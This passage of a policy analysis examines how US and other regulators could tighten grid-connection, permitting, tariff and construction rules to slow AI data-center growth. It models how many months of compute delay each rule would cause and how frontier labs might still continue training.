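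Some pending federal bills would give regulators more power over data centers without letting them consider AI safety. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants to give FERC "sole authority" over certain utilities' rates for data centers above 50 MW (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). The bill is meant to make data centers pay their own costs, so FERC would need another law before it could make service depend on the safety of the models inside.

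## Which rules could be tightened, by whom, and how much AI would slow

Regulators can't refuse a data center because they think its models are dangerous, but they could tighten many rules that have an ordinary grid justification. The table starts with the rules that would most reduce new data center capacity in the area they cover. Of these, only the construction ban was written with AI's dangers in mind.

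| Rule | Who can change it | How quickly | Tightened version | Effect on new capacity | Main way round it | Legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National construction ban (Sanders bill) | Congress | Unlikely before 2029 | As written | Stops most of it | Building abroad | Compensation claims for half-built sites |
| Connection freeze (Texas) | Governor, through ERCOT and the commission | Hours | No large site energized until new laws pass | Stops most grid-connected sites in the state | Private plants; other states | No statute clearly authorizes it |
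| Government selection (Singapore, Quebec) | Cabinet or energy minister | Days to months | No power for new AI sites | Stops most of it, in a small area | Neighboring places | Little, because officials have wide discretion |
| New-supply requirement (Ireland; proposed in New England) | Ireland's regulator; US grid operators, with FERC's approval | Months | No large site starts without new power plants | Large until new plants open | Private plants; other regions | FERC has rejected two PJM versions |
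| Connection studies (FERC's June orders) | FERC and grid operators | 2 to 7 months after a filing | No deadlines and fewer studies a year | Large where the study holds up the site | Private plants; areas outside the six regions | FERC needs evidence that faster studies are unjust |
| Air permits for private plants | State agencies and legislatures | Weeks | No permits for gas plants at data centers | Moderate; large if grid connections stop too | Permits already granted; cleaner equipment | Agencies must approve plants that meet pollution limits |
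| Curtailment (Texas SB 6) | Texas legislature | 2027 session | 500 hours of cuts a year, with no computing on backup power | Small | Leaving the grid; other states | Shortages don't last that long |
| Large-load tariff (Ohio) | State commission | 14 months for the original | Transmission charges several times higher | Small | Paying | Rates must reflect the cost of service |

Rules that decide whether or when a site gets power rank above rules about price because waiting costs AI companies much more than electricity does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, while energy costs and tax incentives were secondary. The Ohio section's figure for idle equipment implies that the same delay would cost about $1 billion if the owner had already bought the chips.

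### Where the cases disagree

A freeze on data centers takes effect sooner if it blocks energization than if it blocks new contracts. Ireland stopped new contracts in 2021 but left existing ones alone, and its data centers kept growing for years. The Texas freeze stopped energization, which kept finished sites from opening. A government that wanted to slow AI within a year would have to block energization. A freeze at that stage also costs companies the most, because they have already built the site.

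The rules also differ in how quickly they could start and how long they would last. Abbott's freeze took one afternoon to start, but the audit that justified it is nearly finished. The Sanders ban would last until Congress ended it, but passing it would probably require a new president. A Texas statute passed in the 2027 session could be both fairly quick and lasting, which makes the Texas legislature one of the more important bodies in the table.

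Curtailment rules can either slow or speed up AI growth. A company would do better to wait a year for firm service only if curtailment reached roughly 1,750 hours a year. If Texas required 500 hours of cuts a year and connected sites a year sooner in return, it would have more AI computing than without the rule.

Halting air permits does little by itself, because a data center with a grid connection doesn't need its own gas plant. When grid connections are also frozen, as in Texas in the autumn of 2026, halting air permits can block the main way around the freeze, which is to build gas plants on site.

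### Does power, chips or money limit AI growth?

A rule that withholds power slows AI only if companies would otherwise have had the chips and money to use that power. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centers in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. All of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

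Chips were probably the scarcest input in the first half of 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 but that chip production had since overtaken it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the bottleneck was silicon wafer supply, "not the power consumption". Renting an Nvidia chip from 2023 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper as they age.

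Several industry leaders have since begun naming power as a constraint on AI again. In the autumn Elon Musk said that power, cooling and infrastructure limit AI more than chips do, and Jensen Huang called power "one of the major bottlenecks", according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had named chips as the bottleneck in the spring. In November he warned chipmakers that they were all counting on the same few customers, who can't open new data centers without limit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*.

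Lisa Su, CEO of the chipmaker AMD, is less worried. She told analysts that AMD knows which buildings will receive its chips and has "good visibility into 2027" on land and power (Gairola, *AMD CEO Lisa Su Addresses AI Infrastructure Bottleneck Fears*). Her answer covered about 3 GW of planned installations, a small part of the market.

Money limits only some companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google persuaded many of the lenders by promising to cover part of their losses if payments stopped. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading AI companies.

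Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are in a weaker position. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that many of them are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from three such companies calls capital the main bottleneck. Even the largest spenders are stretched. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

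Chips limited AI companies in early 2026, but buildings with power will probably matter more as chip deliveries increase in 2027. The limit also varies by company. Musk said that SpaceX aims to add 20 GW of power and cooling next year so that neither will constrain its plan for about 13 GW of computing. A company with that much spare capacity could lose some of its power without leaving any chips idle.

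A strict rule on power could also slow chip production for years after it ended, if companies had expected it to last. CNAS points out that a company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. New chip factories take two to four years to build, and chipmakers' low investment in 2023 and 2024 helped cause the 2026 chip shortage.

### A simple model of the delay

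The amount of capacity that a rule holds back depends on three numbers:

capacity delayed = planned capacity × share covered by the rule × (1 − share that moves or generates its own power)

The cases below assume 15 GW a year of planned data center capacity across the United States. S&P Global expects data centers' demand for grid power to rise from 75.8 GW in 2026 to 134.4 GW in 2030, or about 15 GW a year, according to Quartz (2026). BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2030 and 2035 imply the same rate. Nearly all of the growth is for AI. Gartner, a research firm quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects ordinary servers to use only 1.2% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025.

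Developers' announcements would give a much higher figure, but many of those projects won't open. Uptime Institute expects companies to use about 25% of the power planned for sites above 100 MW (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that 50% of planned capacity gets built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. BloombergNEF's estimates in August implied that the United States had about 250 GW under development. If a quarter of that opened, it would be about four years of growth at 15 GW a year.

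The next step is to turn gigawatts into time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total grows at the same rate, 60% of the compute that exists at the end of a year arrived during that year. A rule that blocks a tenth of the year's additions therefore leaves the total 6% smaller. The delay is the time that normal growth would take to make up the difference:

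months of delay = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share of total compute missing)) ÷ ln(2.5)

Losing 6% of all compute would equal a delay of about 0.8 months. Losing half would equal a delay of nine months, because total compute doubles in that time.

The three cases assume that a rule applies throughout 2027 and that companies can't use the affected chips elsewhere that year. The estimates of worldwide delay also assume that three-quarters of new compute would have gone to the United States.

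| Case | Share covered | Share that escapes | Capacity delayed | Delay in US compute | Delay in world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: Texas extends its connection freeze for a year | 20% | 50% | 1.5 GW | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| Middle: Texas and PJM refuse large sites that bring no new power | 50% | 40% | 4.5 GW | 2.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Severe: Congress bans construction of AI data centers | 80% | 10% | 10.8 GW | 7.4 months | 5.1 months |

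The shares are rough estimates. BloombergNEF found that the Texas freeze affected nearly a fifth of US capacity under development, and about half of planned Texas capacity will generate at least some of its own power. PJM expects about 5 GW of new data center demand a year, a third of the national total, so Texas and PJM together account for about half. Fewer sites avoid the limits in the middle case because more developers would be competing for the same turbines. Private power plants would not get around a construction ban, so developers could only build abroad, which takes longer than a year. Owners could still install equipment in finished buildings, and small sites would be exempt.

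The mild case may be too low. Rystad Energy's estimate for a new Texas permit pause is about 3 GW, twice the mild case, partly because such a pause also blocks private plants. At 3 GW, world compute would be delayed by about 1.2 months.

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and gives the delay in world compute, in months.

| Assumption | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
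| As above | 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 percentage points more capacity escapes | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| The rule lasts two years | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Two years, and 20 points more escapes | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| The US would have received 60% of new compute | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| World compute triples each year | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| A fifth of planned capacity would have had no chips | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

Planned capacity isn't on the list because it doesn't change the delay. If developers were going to add 25 GW instead of 15 GW, a rule would block more gigawatts, but the total would also grow faster. The growth rate of compute barely matters for a similar reason.

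If chips are scarcer than sites, as in the last row, some buildings would have stood partly empty without the rule, and companies can put the chips meant for a blocked site there. The mild rule then has no effect, and the middle one loses more than half of its effect. The severe rule's effect hardly changes, because the rule removes far more sites than there were partly empty buildings.

Making a rule last longer adds less delay than one might expect, because turbines ordered in the first year arrive in the second and new sites open in other states or countries. If the share of capacity that escapes the middle rule rises by 20 percentage points by the end of the second year, the rule will have delayed world compute by 1.8 months, about the same as after one year.

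The delay may also shrink once the rule ends. Developers can keep building during a freeze on connections, as many did in Texas, and then open a backlog of finished sites at once. A construction ban leaves no backlog, so its effects would last longer. The model leaves out the drop in chip orders that a long ban might cause, so the severe case could be worse than estimated.

Efficiency gains may offset part of the loss. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the past year, while compute grew 2.6 times.

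### Why frontier training could continue

Losing five months of compute growth would not necessarily delay the most capable models by five months, because existing sites would keep running under every rule in the table and a company whose growth was restricted would decide which work to protect. The largest existing site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can already draw about 1,037 MW for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

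AI companies use compute to serve users and to develop new models. Ostrovsky reports that they use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release as on final training runs. Ostrovsky also reports that final runs took less than a quarter of development compute at the three companies Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI.

Suppose a company has 6 GW at the end of 2026 and plans to have 12 GW a year later, split equally between serving users and development. These totals are close to outside forecasts for OpenAI.

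| Case | Power at the end of 2027 | Left for users if development gets its planned 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 GW | 6 GW |
| Middle | 10.2 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Severe | 7.7 GW | 1.7 GW |

In the middle case the company could carry out its whole development plan and still serve its users with 40% more power than at the start of the year. It would grow more slowly and earn less. In the severe case it would have to cut service to existing customers by almost half, and those customers help pay for the research. It would probably cut development too. A final training run using 1.5 GW, a quarter of the planned development power, would still be possible, but the company would have less power for the experiments that improve each new model.

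Companies already make choices like these. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's paying customers hit usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A chatbot company can also send easy questions to a smaller model, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains. CNAS lists cuts to research and smaller training runs among other options, so companies don't always protect research first.

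The leading companies could also take compute from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran products such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. Compute can change hands quickly. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, plus part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

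That reserve is shrinking. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has grown about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. A rule adopted around 2030 would therefore slow frontier companies more directly than the same rule would today.

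Compute is also only one cause of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI helping researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

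Power still matters despite that finding, because AI assistants need compute too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If that continues, a company short of power will have to choose between running its researchers' agents and serving its customers.

### Slowing all data centers or only the largest

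AI servers account for 31% of the electricity that data centers use worldwide in 2026, according to Gartner. The rest includes ordinary servers, which run services like email, banking and hospital records, and the cooling for both kinds. A general freeze on new grid connections would leave existing services running, but those that needed to expand would compete with AI companies for the remaining data center space.

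AI companies would usually win that competition, because they can easily outbid a university or a hospital for space. CNAS already sees a risk that chip scarcity will price researchers out of AI computing. A general freeze could therefore do more harm to ordinary users than to frontier AI, at least in its first years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that moratoriums could hold back cloud and quantum computing as well as AI.

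A limit on site size would be much more selective. The five largest planned AI data centers tracked by Epoch AI should each reach 1,531 to 2,263 MW of computing power by 2028, or 9.1 GW in total. A cap of 1,000 MW per site would remove 4.1 GW of that, about a quarter of one year's growth in the United States. No hospital or bank needs a site that large, so ordinary services would lose little.

Developers could build the missing 4.1 GW elsewhere, so a cap would hardly reduce total compute. It would mainly make the largest training runs harder, because thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a study that outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The study predicted that developers would build multi-gigawatt sites before trying this. A cap would push them to spread out training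 earlier than planned, which would probably slow them for a time but not stop them.

A size limit is also more likely to hold up in court than most rules in the table, because the sudden loss of a very large site can endanger the grid. That risk led to the Texas ride-through rules, and a grid operator could cite it to defend a cap without considering what the computers do. Kahrl and Frick show that regulators already set size thresholds ranging from 15 MW for data centers at East Kentucky Power Cooperative to 500 MW at We Energies in Wisconsin.

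The same justification limits what the cap could achieve. An operator worried about sudden losses would have to accept a larger site if it had enough batteries to stay connected through a fault, or if it were split between separate parts of the grid. The operator also couldn't apply the cap to a site with no grid connection. Colossus 2, one of the five largest planned sites, relies on its own gas turbines.
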